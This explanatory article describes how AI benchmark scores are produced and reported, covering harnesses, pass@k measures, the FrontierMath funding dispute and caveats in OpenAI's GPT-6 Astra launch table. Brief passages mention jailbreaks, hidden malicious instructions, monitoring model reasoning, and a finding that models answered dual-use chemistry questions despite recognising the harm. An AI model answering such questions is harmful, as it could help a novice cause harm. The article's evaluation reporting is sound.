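# Who Sets the Benchmarks for Frontier AI Models, and How Labs Report Their Scores

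## From a test to a published score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. The tasks can be exam questions, software bugs to fix or errands on a simulated computer. When a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind releases a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time), it publishes the model's scores on a selection of benchmarks. A score that the developer produced and published itself is called a self-reported score. Such scores usually appear in the launch announcement and in the system card (some developers call it a model card), which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or checks its claims.

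The vocabulary is not settled. In its guide *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks and "testing run" for the whole activity. According to a footnote in the guide, others call the single set a benchmark and the whole activity an evaluation.

### One task, from prompt to percentage

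Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks, each a bug from a public software project. In one task, a user has complained that a program for booking meeting rooms rejects every booking that runs past midnight. The project's programmers fixed the bug long ago, so the benchmark's author already has a working repair and tests for it. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark from 2023, has this design. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, the model receives the complaint and the code before the repair, as a maintainer of the project would have.

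The model starts with a prompt. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the fairly simple one that the organisation uses for its own runs on a cleaned-up subset of the benchmark. It covers the complaint, the code, the available tools and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model may use. It also includes an instruction to leave the project's tests alone, because the grader will use them and a sensible reorganisation of the code could otherwise count as a failure.

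A language model only produces text, so during a test, software called a harness opens the files and runs the commands for it. The harness sends the prompt, reads the model's reply, carries out the command in a sealed-off copy of the project and returns the output. It repeats these steps until the model submits a repair or runs out of budget. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the agent harness, which lets the model act, from the evaluation harness, which hands out the tasks, records every step, grades the results and adds them up. An agent test measures the model and its agent harness together, so a new harness can change the score even if the model stays the same.

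In the booking program, the model finds that the code compares times of day and ignores dates, so half past midnight counts as earlier than eleven at night. It writes a patch, which the evaluation harness applies to a clean copy of the code. The harness then runs two groups of tests: three that failed on the old code and should now pass, and 140 that passed before and should still pass. Suppose the patch lets the late bookings through but also accepts a booking that ends before it starts, causing one of the 140 tests to fail. Because there is no partial credit, the attempt scores zero even though the patch fixed the user's complaint.

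A model's output varies from run to run, so it may fail a task once and solve it on the next attempt. Evaluators therefore often run several attempts, or trials, on each task. Suppose a model gets four trials on each of 200 tasks. It solves 120 tasks every time, solves 40 in exactly two trials, and never solves the other 40. Its score could be reported as 70% (the share of trials that succeeded), 80% (the share of tasks solved at least once), or 60% (the share of tasks solved every time).

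| Measure | What it counts | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | Success in a single attempt, averaged over the trials | (480 + 80) / 800 | 70% |
| pass@4 | Tasks solved at least once in four attempts | 160 / 200 | 80% |
| pass^4 | Tasks solved in all four attempts | 120 / 200 | 60% |

All of these figures are correct. Anthropic recommends pass@k (here k is 4) for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents that must succeed every time. A reader who sees "80%" without the name of the measure cannot tell which kind of performance it describes.

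Even the plain 70% can mean two things. *New Report*, a February 2026 notice on statistical models from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is the model's performance on these 200 bugs. Generalized accuracy is its performance on the much larger population of similar bugs, and it is less certain because the 200 are only a sample. A company that wants help with its own software needs the generalized figure. NIST notes that evaluators often don't say clearly which one they are estimating.

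Many benchmarks have a simpler setup. GPQA-Diamond has 198 science questions with four options each, and a short program can extract the chosen letter from the model's answer. When a task has many acceptable answers, such as writing a research summary, a second language model often grades the response using a written rubric. Evaluators calibrate these automatic graders against human graders, who are slow and expensive.

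### Who handles a score

Six kinds of organisation can touch a score, roughly in this order:

1. The benchmark author chooses the tasks, the scoring rule and the difficulty, and decides when to retire the benchmark.
2. The developer chooses which benchmarks to run on its model, with what harness and budget, and which results to publish.
3. The independent tester chooses its own harness and settings and reruns the benchmark, with whatever access to the model the developer sells or grants.
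4. The ranking site decides which models to list and how to turn results into an order; on an arena, the results are users' votes between two anonymous answers.
5. The standards body controls the text of an agreed method for running or reporting tests, though usually not whether anyone follows it.
6. The regulator can, within the law, oblige a developer to test a model, disclose results or admit outside evaluators.

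One organisation can hold several of these positions. OpenAI develops models, and it also cleaned up SWE-bench to produce SWE-bench Verified, on which it and its competitors then reported scores. NIST writes guidance on testing and houses a centre that tests models. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, point out that evaluators may have a conflict of interest when developers pay them or buy their services. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) claims that most of the organisations behind the serious frontier benchmarks have some tie to the systems they evaluate, through employment, funding or access. If true, that is a reason to examine the scores more closely, although it does not establish that any particular score is wrong.

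The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a standard as a document based on consensus and approved by a recognised body, a definition NIST (2026) cites in its slides on the standards landscape. Most of what NIST itself has issued on AI benchmarks is voluntary guidance, which carries less formal weight than a standard in this sense.

### Quality scores and safety scores

Labs use some scores to advertise a product and others to help decide whether a model is safe to release, and with what restrictions. They produce both kinds the same way, using tasks, a harness and a grader to arrive at a percentage, and sometimes they use the same benchmark. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* that it repaired this coding benchmark partly because it was potentially relevant to the Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules for tracking dangerous capabilities.

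A high score has a different meaning when a benchmark tests potentially dangerous knowledge. One recent example is DualChem, a set of 600 realistic chemistry questions whose answers could serve a harmless purpose or a harmful one. The data company Scale AI built it with NIST's testing centre, which was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until its renaming this autumn as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, with the best near 67%. The best model's developer would put that result in its launch announcement if it came from an ordinary chemistry exam, but on DualChem it is a warning about how much a novice could learn. Scale also found that models answered most questions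 even when they had recognised the potential for harm, which is a finding about their safeguards.

Developers have less incentive to question a low score on a test of dangerous capability than on a coding test. A coding score that is too low loses the developer sales, which is a strong reason to find the fault and rerun the test. A low score for dangerous capability removes an obstacle to release, so a weak test may go unnoticed. This is why elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance, matters so much in safety work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that evaluators who neglect it can miss capabilities that a model does not display under default settings.

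A test's purpose also affects the rest of its set-up. The Network's guide suggests average accuracy as a measure of typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment. In the invented benchmark, a firm that needs dependable repairs should look at the 60%, while someone worried about an attacker who can try again should look at the 80%. Safeguards matter too, because a model that can answer but refuses to will score badly. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that, for tests related to national security, developers frequently give the US centre versions with the safeguards reduced or removed.

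Anyone with a paid account can rerun a public coding benchmark on a released model and publish the result, but testing an unreleased model requires the developer's cooperation. The agreements that Edwards described, which Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, let government evaluators test models before release and allow for work in classified settings. EU law requires developers of the general-purpose models with the greatest potential for harm to evaluate them, whereas NIST's guidance on benchmark testing is voluntary.

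### Who relies on the scores, and what an error costs

Buyers are the most obvious audience. Dave and colleagues compare AI capability to a credence good, a product whose quality customers cannot directly assess, so they rely on the score instead. A company that chooses a model because of an inflated coding score discovers the problem after it has paid for the licences and the integration work. Large buyers have started to protect themselves. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles much of the US government's purchasing, arranged for CAISI to help it choose and interpret benchmarks and test models in real federal workflows, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. Tests on the buyer's own work are probably the best defence, and they also save time. Anthropic says that teams with such tests can move to a new model in days,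 while teams without them need weeks of checking.

Investors act on performance claims, so a false score can send capital to the wrong company. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, major US technology stocks temporarily lost more than a trillion dollars in value, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. Investors were reacting to R1's performance relative to its cost, so benchmark scores were only part of the news.

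Journalists use scores and leaderboards to report on the state of AI, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) observes that doing so perpetuates them. An error in a reported score misinforms the public about how fast the technology is moving. It can also reach governments, because regulators cannot observe a model's capabilities directly and, according to Dave and colleagues, depend on public results, incident reports and media coverage. An official who checks a published score against press coverage may only find the same score repeated. The error can then lead to a rule aimed at the wrong danger, or to no rule where one was needed.

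Developers may have the most at stake. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all tied deployment decisions to internal capability thresholds. A company may release a dangerous model with inadequate safeguards if a test understates its capabilities, or delay a product and restrict users unnecessarily if the test overstates them. The first error is worse because a company can reverse a delay but may not be able to reverse a release.

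How often published scores are wrong depends on the test. Epoch AI found that developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond match those from independent runs. Stanford HAI, looking across the field, notes documented cases of models scoring lower in independent tests than their developers had reported. Both findings can hold because testing a coding agent with tools and a budget requires the tester to make many more choices than running a multiple-choice test like GPQA-Diamond.

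### Why no single body sets the metrics

The question "how good is this model?" has no single answer. In *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021), a planning draft that predates today's chatbots, NIST wrote that it did not believe one meaningful metric could cover all of AI, and that even with great effort it could not address every application individually. In its 2026 work on statistics, NIST likewise rejects any universal formula for quantifying performance and leaves evaluators to choose a method based on the evaluation's goals and the data.

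Nobody needs a licence to publish a benchmark, and developers can generally ignore one without permission. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had helped to repair, and advised other developers to do the same. The advice may be influential, but it came from a competitor, and other developers did not have to follow it. Official guidance is relatively new. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, released as a draft in January 2026, described consistent practices in the field as "only beginning to emerge".

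Stanford HAI reports that tests meant to last for years become too easy for models within months. A standards body that works by consensus would therefore struggle to agree on a set of tasks before the leading models mastered them. It could more plausibly agree on how to run and report a test, whatever the tasks are.

The nearest thing to a central examiner is a NIST programme, which MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reported in July 2026. NIST keeps the test data away from developers and scores every model with the same metrics, initially on vision-language tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. But outside experts can supply the datasets, and participation is voluntary for model developers. In practice, the people who write the tests still choose what to measure. *The Benchmark Ceiling* reports that a small number of academic laboratories, industry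 consortia and individual organisations control most of the benchmarks used for serious comparison of frontier models.

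## Who writes the benchmarks and decides when to replace them

Before any model is tested, a benchmark's author has already decided much of what its scores can mean. FrontierMath, for example, is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI launched in November 2024. Expert mathematicians write original problems and vet them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. Each problem must have an answer that a computer can check, often a whole number. The model submits a short Python program that returns its answer, and it gets one point for a right answer and none for a wrong or missing one. Epoch has published 12 of the 338 problems, which lets outsiders see what the test looks like. It keeps the rest private so that developers cannot train on them.

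The scoring rule limits the subject matter because a computer can check a number or a precisely specified object far more easily than a written proof. In July 2026 Epoch launched a successor, FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of questions that no mathematician has solved. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* acknowledges that the need for automatic checking skews this set towards combinatorics and number theory, excludes many important questions, and may favour the kind of mathematics that suits AI best.

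Every lab is expected to report certain benchmarks largely because people already use them. Epoch AI began its testing programme with GPQA-Diamond and MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, because they were convenient to run, often used by researchers, and not yet saturated, meaning that leading models' scores were still low enough to tell the models apart. Once several developers report a benchmark, a competitor that leaves it out invites questions. Stanford HAI's timeline of major 2025 releases gives SWE-bench Verified scores for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (about 64%), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (77%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (76%).

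### Academics, labs and governments as authors

Academic authors usually have little money and no model to sell. SWE-bench, released in October 2023 by researchers mostly at Princeton University, avoided the cost of commissioning tasks by using 2,294 already solved problems from twelve open-source Python projects. The best model the researchers tried solved about 2%. This method is cheap and the tasks are real, but the solutions were on the public web from the start. The researchers also had little control over how labs used the benchmark, and labs ended up reporting scores on a subset that OpenAI had cleaned up.

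OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 to measure how well models do paid professional tasks. Experienced people from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own jobs, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared each model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. OpenAI published 220 of the 1,320 tasks. Few university groups could pay for that much expert labour, but OpenAI also controls the choice of occupations, the grading method and the unpublished tasks.

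Governments have a different advantage in that they know which dangers worry them. DualChem, the test of potentially dangerous chemistry knowledge, came out of a February 2025 research agreement between Scale AI and the US testing centre now called CAISSI. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry after Scale asked which area of national security to start with. According to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026), CAISSI and other government experts advised on the scope and question categories. Chemists, most with advanced degrees, wrote the 600 questions, and PhD-level reviewers checked them.

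Scale also tested people with a bachelor's degree in chemistry, who scored about 32% on dual-use tasks without help and about 48% with a model's help. The difference is direct evidence of how much a model adds to a person's abilities, which a model's own score cannot provide. The assisted participants still did no better than the average model, which scored about 50%.

Scale withholds the DualChem questions because, Fenkell says, models overfit to widely distributed tests, so governments need their own. The argument is sound, but it is also a sales pitch, since he told FedScoop that Scale could build such tests "over and over again" for other subjects. Keeping the questions secret protects them from being used in training, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to judge their quality.

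### The FrontierMath funding dispute

Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark looked independent of the AI labs because Epoch is a non-profit with no model of its own. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, according to Fortune (2025). Earlier models had solved less than 2% of it. The same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support. Earlier versions had not mentioned the company. In January 2025 *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the connection.

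Epoch AI set out its terms with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else. The technology investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot.

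Epoch did not say what OpenAI paid. A commenter on the LessWrong post used Epoch's job advertisements, which offered $300 to $1,000 per problem, to estimate a total cost of $400,000 to $2 million. The commenter assumed about a thousand problems, so the estimate is probably too high for an order of 300.

The contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing the company's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before the November launch and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. It then named OpenAI as a partner but did not explain until the January dispute who owned the problems or who could see the solutions.

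Epoch's statements about what it could tell the mathematicians seem to conflict. Tamay Besiroglu, then its associate director, replied to the LessWrong post that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the data. In its official clarification, Epoch said it could have told contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both can be true if Epoch could mention a sponsor but not name it, and Besiroglu said that some mathematicians were told only that. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), its director, Jaime Sevilla, admitted that Epoch had told only the contributors who explicitly asked.

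Accounts of the holdout set also conflicted. Besiroglu described it as an existing safeguard, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing it and had not yet verified o3's 25%. The official clarification supports Glazer, since it described the set as nearly final. OpenAI therefore announced the score before Epoch could check it on unseen problems. Glazer personally thought the score was legitimate.

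It is unclear whether OpenAI's access to FrontierMath inflated the result. Epoch had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems, and OpenAI's side said that it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. Commenters on LessWrong pointed to a gap in the agreement. Without training on the problems, a developer can still run many experimental versions of a model against a benchmark and keep whichever changes raise the score. No other lab had the same opportunity.

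Some later evidence comes from Tier 4, a harder set that OpenAI also commissioned. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, while Epoch held back the other 20. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the held-back problems (25%) and three of those OpenAI could see (11%). If access had helped, one would expect the reverse. Eight solved problems are too few to settle whether it did, though, and they are not evidence about o3.

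In its defence, Epoch says that good problems are expensive and that it approached several potential funders before partnering with OpenAI, which contributed expertise as well as money. It also says that clients typically own the work they commission. Sevilla argued that a hard mathematics test would show the public how well AI could solve new problems, and that FrontierMath's popularity had justified the bet. Besiroglu added that labs also benefit from tests their models have not seen.

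These are good reasons for taking the money, but they do not excuse the secrecy, and Epoch did not claim they did. Besiroglu called the lack of transparency a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder. Sevilla wrote that OpenAI's exclusive access "has diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models". In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer described the episode as the collapse of FrontierMath, which was an overstatement because researchers and labs kept using the benchmark.

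In January 2025 Epoch promised to tell all future contributors who was paying and who would have access to their work. By June it had also committed to owning its future benchmarks and offering AI companies equitable access. Open Problems follows these rules. Epoch alone owns it, and any company can buy the programs that check solutions. In *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI commits to offering every company the same terms. OpenAI was the only buyer at the July 2026 launch, so it again had access that its competitors lacked, although this time they could have bought it too. OpenAI also still has exclusive access to part of the older benchmark under the original arrangement.

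### Saturation, and who can retire a test

Stanford HAI also says that harder tests often stay useful for a few years rather than months. SWE-bench Verified was a standard benchmark for about eighteen months after its release in August 2024. On Stanford's scale, where 100% is the human baseline, the best performance rose from about 60% in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025. The unscaled scores were lower, and GPT-5.1's 76% in November 2025 left room for improvement. When OpenAI dropped the benchmark in February 2026, it cited faulty tasks and leaked answers, so saturation was only part of the reason.

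OpenAI could only advise other developers to follow, and the academics who created the original could not make OpenAI continue. In practice, a public benchmark falls out of use when enough of the developers readers care about stop reporting it. Independent testers also have some influence. As MATH Level 5 neared saturation, Epoch added harder problems modelled on an American competition, and later FrontierMath, to the tests it ran. Epoch's readers then saw different comparisons, but developers could still advertise their scores on the older test.

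The owner and funder of a privately owned benchmark have more control over it. OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath problems and for the harder ones that became Tier 4, which it had commissioned by January 2025, a month after announcing o3. Epoch wrote the problems and ran the public comparison. In June 2026, Epoch issued a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of the problems.

Epoch retires questions from Open Problems one at a time instead of retiring the whole test. It removes a problem once a model or a person solves it, because a second solution would not be a discovery. It does not publish a percentage score for each model. Epoch says it charges for access partly because each solution uses up a problem that was expensive to make.

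Evaluators who retire a whole safety benchmark as saturated because its average score is high could lose questions that still give a warning. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined tests of biological knowledge that could be used for harm. They used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together. Many tasks no longer gave useful information, but a harder group still separated the models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter for real-world risks.

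Finding a replacement is the harder part. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) argues that developers have a much clearer method for raising scores than anyone has for creating meaningful frontier benchmarks. The labs have the money to try to create them, which makes their motives for doing so more important.

### Are lab-made benchmarks marketing?

A lab that writes its own benchmark can favor its own models. It can pick a subject in which they are improving, decide how much each skill counts, and choose which models to compare. In November 2026 OpenAI released MedChemBench, a set of problems in designing medicines, and announced it in *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* According to Infobae's *OpenAI creó una prueba para medir si la IA puede razonar* (2026), the company took material for its 99 problems from 117 scientific papers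 and patents and tested eleven models, all its own. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, earned 84.5% of the available credit, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol earned 58.2%. Readers can tell from the results that OpenAI's newer models beat its older ones, but not whether a competitor's model would have done better.

The choice of weights matters as much. GPT-6 Astra scored 83.3% overall, with 95.4% for reconstructing molecular structures but only about half the credit for selecting compounds and for predicting numerical properties. Giving more weight to selection and prediction, which are closer to the decisions a drug chemist has to make, would have produced a much lower overall score for the same answers.

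But OpenAI disclosed that weakness itself. It also warned that the results do not show that its models can discover drugs, and that it could not rule out that the models had already seen the published sources. An advertisement would be unlikely to include these admissions. GDPval is stronger evidence against the charge, because in OpenAI's first published results Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 ranked above OpenAI's own GPT-5. A sceptic can reply that a test showing AI doing paid work helps to sell AI in general, whichever model ranks first. That is a fair objection to the choice of subject, but not to the accuracy of the ranking.

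Labs can also measure things that outsiders cannot. They can test unreleased models, track a skill across versions during training, remove safeguards to see what a model can do without them, and set tasks from their own confidential work. But a lab that tests every experimental version on its own benchmark can end up choosing the version that suits the benchmark, which was the worry about FrontierMath. Publishing some of the tasks, as OpenAI did with 220 from GDPval, lets competitors and independent testers check results on those tasks, but also makes the tasks available for training.

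## What labs publish when they release a model

Most readers first see benchmark scores in the comparison table that a lab publishes on launch day. The detail that explains a score is often in one of several other documents the lab publishes at about the same time.

### The documents of a release

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026 with an announcement for customers. *GPT-6 Astra* starts with the company's best results, including 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, then describes what the model can do in office work, coding and science. It includes praise from companies that tried the model early. One of them, the coding company Cognition, cites state-of-the-art results on its internal benchmark, which outsiders cannot check. The comparison table comes near the end, followed by 17 footnotes.

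OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) the same day. It mostly covers safety, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads, and how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. Most of the coding and office-work scores are in the announcement instead.

Anthropic puts both kinds of score in one document. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, about 40 of them on general capabilities. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted users can use Mythos, which will help with more sensitive biology and security work. Anthropic says which one it tested each time. It ran most of the tests itself but generally took other developers' figures from their publications or from public leaderboards,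 so two scores in the same row of a table may come from different companies using different methods.

Google gave little detail about its testing when it released Gemini 2.5 in 2025, but it has published a separate methodology document with later releases.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, usually publish their scores in a technical report or in a model card next to the files. Meta's model card for Llama 4, released in April 2025, listed the metric beside each score and the number of worked examples in the prompt. In its report on R1, DeepSeek gave the settings it used to generate answers and said it typically averaged results over 4 to 64 answers per question. These details matter more for open-weight models because customers can run them in many different ways. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer MiniMax found that scores on tau-bench, a test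 of customer-service agents, differed by 23 percentage points between its own programming interface and the standard one.

### OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's table has 40 rows in nine groups. Its columns cover Astra, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, three Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and Opus 5) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. It has no models from Meta, xAI or Chinese developers, and Gemini has scores in only eight rows. In 13 rows, no other company's model has a score, so Astra can be compared only with GPT-5.6 Sol.

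In the other 27 rows, Astra leads in 21, ties for first place in one and trails in these five:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% (Fable 5.1) |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61.2 | 65.7 (Fable 5.1) |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 67.0 | 68.1 (Opus 5) |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 64.5% | 64.9% (Fable 5) |
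| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | 53.5% (Fable 5) |

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions, on which Astra scores below all three Anthropic models. The two indices come from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs benchmarks independently and combines the results into one number. The FrontierCode gaps are probably too small to matter. OpenAI deserves some credit for including rows where Astra trails. But on the same page it calls Astra "the best model for software engineering to date", even though Astra trails in three of the six coding rows.

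A note below the table applies to all the scores: "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." Effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers, so OpenAI reports the result from whichever setting did best. This is a fair way to show what a model can do, but OpenAI doesn't identify the best setting in the table, and it may differ from one row to the next, so a customer can't tell which setting to pay for. The notes also don't give the number of trials behind any score.

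Several footnotes affect how the scores should be read. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra's 99.9% comes from OpenAI's own harness with two changed settings, while the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, measured 62.7% with its standard harness. On a test of writing attacks on recently discovered flaws in the Chrome browser, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. OpenAI explains in a footnote that a limit of 300 turns held Sol back, and that Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. Astra's score is about seven times Sol's 5.5%, but only a little over three times the 11.5%.

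Some rows compare models that were tested differently. On BenchCAD, a computer-aided design benchmark, the Claude scores come from a version of the evaluation that Anthropic modified in three ways. On FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction to write clean code and avoid unnecessary test files, similar to the one in its Codex product. OpenAI says it didn't optimise the wording for the test, but doesn't mention giving competitors an equivalent instruction. For a health benchmark, OpenAI tested the Claude models itself with GPT-5.4 as the grader, and used Opus 5's answers where Fable 5.1 was blocked from answering.

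Safeguards make the comparison with Anthropic harder still. OpenAI left both Fable models out of three biology and drug-design tests because they refused most of the questions, so readers can't infer from the empty cells what the models know. In two other rows, one on locating items on a screen and one on exploiting software flaws, the scores in the Fable columns are from Mythos, which most customers cannot use.

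Scores with and without safeguards can differ by several points. R&D World (2026) compared the previous pair of models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, and listed 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5. The two share the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, but when a safety filter stops Fable 5, the older Opus 4.8 takes over the task. On other tests, a blocked task scores zero, as happened with Fable 5.1 on OSWorld 2.0, according to the software company Vellum. The score with safeguards is the right one for an ordinary customer, though the other is better for judging what the underlying model could do.

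Even a benchmark's name may not be enough to identify the test. In the table, Astra scores 49.3% on MedChemBench, OpenAI's drug-design test, which was still internal at the time. Astra scored 83.3% on the version OpenAI released later. The difference may come from a change in the scoring rule. The later figure is a share of the available credit, but OpenAI does not explain in the table how it calculated the earlier one.

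### Partial credit on OSWorld 2.0

Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. When the benchmark came out in June 2026, the highest score reported with it was 20.6%. A reader comparing the two scores might conclude that AI systems had more than tripled their success at computer work in under three months.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, describes 108 long tasks in office programs, specialist software and imitation websites. In one, the model has to file an expense claim using receipts, emails and bank records, and a new email changes the situation partway through. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. At the end, the grader checks the state of the computer against a list of checkpoints, averaging about 27 per task. The main measure counts a task as completed only if the model passes every checkpoint. The paper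 also reports a partial score, which gives credit for the checkpoints passed.

*RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that improve by exploring new environments, sets out both calculations. If sᵢ is the score on task i, from 0 to 1, and there are N tasks, then:

- Partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N
- Full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks, each with 27 equally weighted checkpoints, and misses one checkpoint on every task. It scores 96% on partial credit and 0% on full completion. The missed checkpoint could be a trivial detail or an essential step, such as submitting an expense claim.

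The 20.6% in the benchmark paper is Claude Opus 4.8's full-completion score. Its partial score in the same run was 54.8%. Astra's 72.6% is a partial score, so the fair comparison is with 54.8%. About two thirds of the apparent jump from 20.6% to 72.6% comes from the change of measure.

Not all of the remaining 18 points reflect progress either, because the task sets differ. OpenAI used a later version of the benchmark and only the tasks that work without internet access, which *RSIAgent* reports as 82 of the 108. OpenAI labels the row in its table "offline set, partial score", but higher up on the page, where it promotes Astra's speed at computer use, it gives the 72.6% without mentioning partial credit.

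OpenAI gives no full-completion score for Astra. The closest comparison is an agent from Simular, a company that co-authored the benchmark. According to a tracker run by Steel.dev, Simular reports a partial score of 73.0%, almost the same as Astra's, and a full-completion score of 28.25%. Astra's full-completion score could be higher or lower, depending on whether its missed checkpoints fall on a few tasks or are spread over many.

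XLANG Lab has a good argument for recording partial credit. Pass-or-fail scoring gives the same zero to a model that does nothing useful and one that finishes most of the work but skips the final check. Partial scores are better for tracking gradual improvement, but someone who wants to hand over a job without supervising it needs to know how often the model finishes. XLANG Lab found that full completion fell towards zero on the longest tasks while partial scores stayed high. Epoch AI uses full completion in its chart of the benchmark and keeps the partial scores in its data.

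### How three labs ran SWE-bench Verified

Scores on SWE-bench Verified should have been easier to compare, since each of its 500 tasks is pass or fail. The labs nevertheless ran it in different ways, and Anthropic changed its own method repeatedly:

| Model | Tasks | Tools and reasoning | Trials averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | Command line, file editor and planning tool | – |
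| Claude 4 | 500 | No planning tool; reasoning off | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | Apparently as for Claude 4 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | Reasoning on | 25 |
| Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 | – | Maximum reasoning effort | 5 |
| OpenAI's o3-mini | 477 | – | 4 |
| Google's Gemini 3 | Apparently 500 | Command line, file tool and submit tool | 10 |

In the later releases for which OpenAI described its method, it used the same 477 tasks. Epoch AI's account supports this for two of those models, o3 and o4-mini. Epoch AI attributes the 23 missing tasks to infrastructure problems.

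Leaving out 23 tasks can change a ranking. Stanford HAI's timeline lists GPT-5.1 at about 76% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 77%. If OpenAI again used 477 tasks, GPT-5.1 solved about 363 of them. Its score on the full set would have been about 72.5% if it had failed all 23 missing tasks and about 77% if it had solved them all. Anthropic's lead could therefore have been anywhere from zero to four and a half points, before allowing for differences in tools or reasoning.

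Averaging over 25 trials instead of 5 makes a model's score less dependent on luck, but doesn't raise it on average. Turning reasoning on, however, can change how well the model performs. When Anthropic showed scores for successive Claude models side by side, a reader could easily have credited the newer model with a gain that came partly from the new method.

OpenAI has similarly changed how it tests its models on AIME, an American mathematics competition. For o1, it used majority voting, which takes the model's most common answer from 64 attempts at each question. For o3, it used 8 attempts. By GPT-5, it seems to have dropped the voting and let the model use tools instead. OpenAI warned in a footnote against directly comparing results with and without tools.

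Labs have practical reasons for these changes. The weeks before a launch are hectic, and tests fail for reasons unrelated to the model. If a technical fault ruins three of ten planned trials when everyone else is ready to release the model, the evaluation team may report an average of fewer trials rather than start again.

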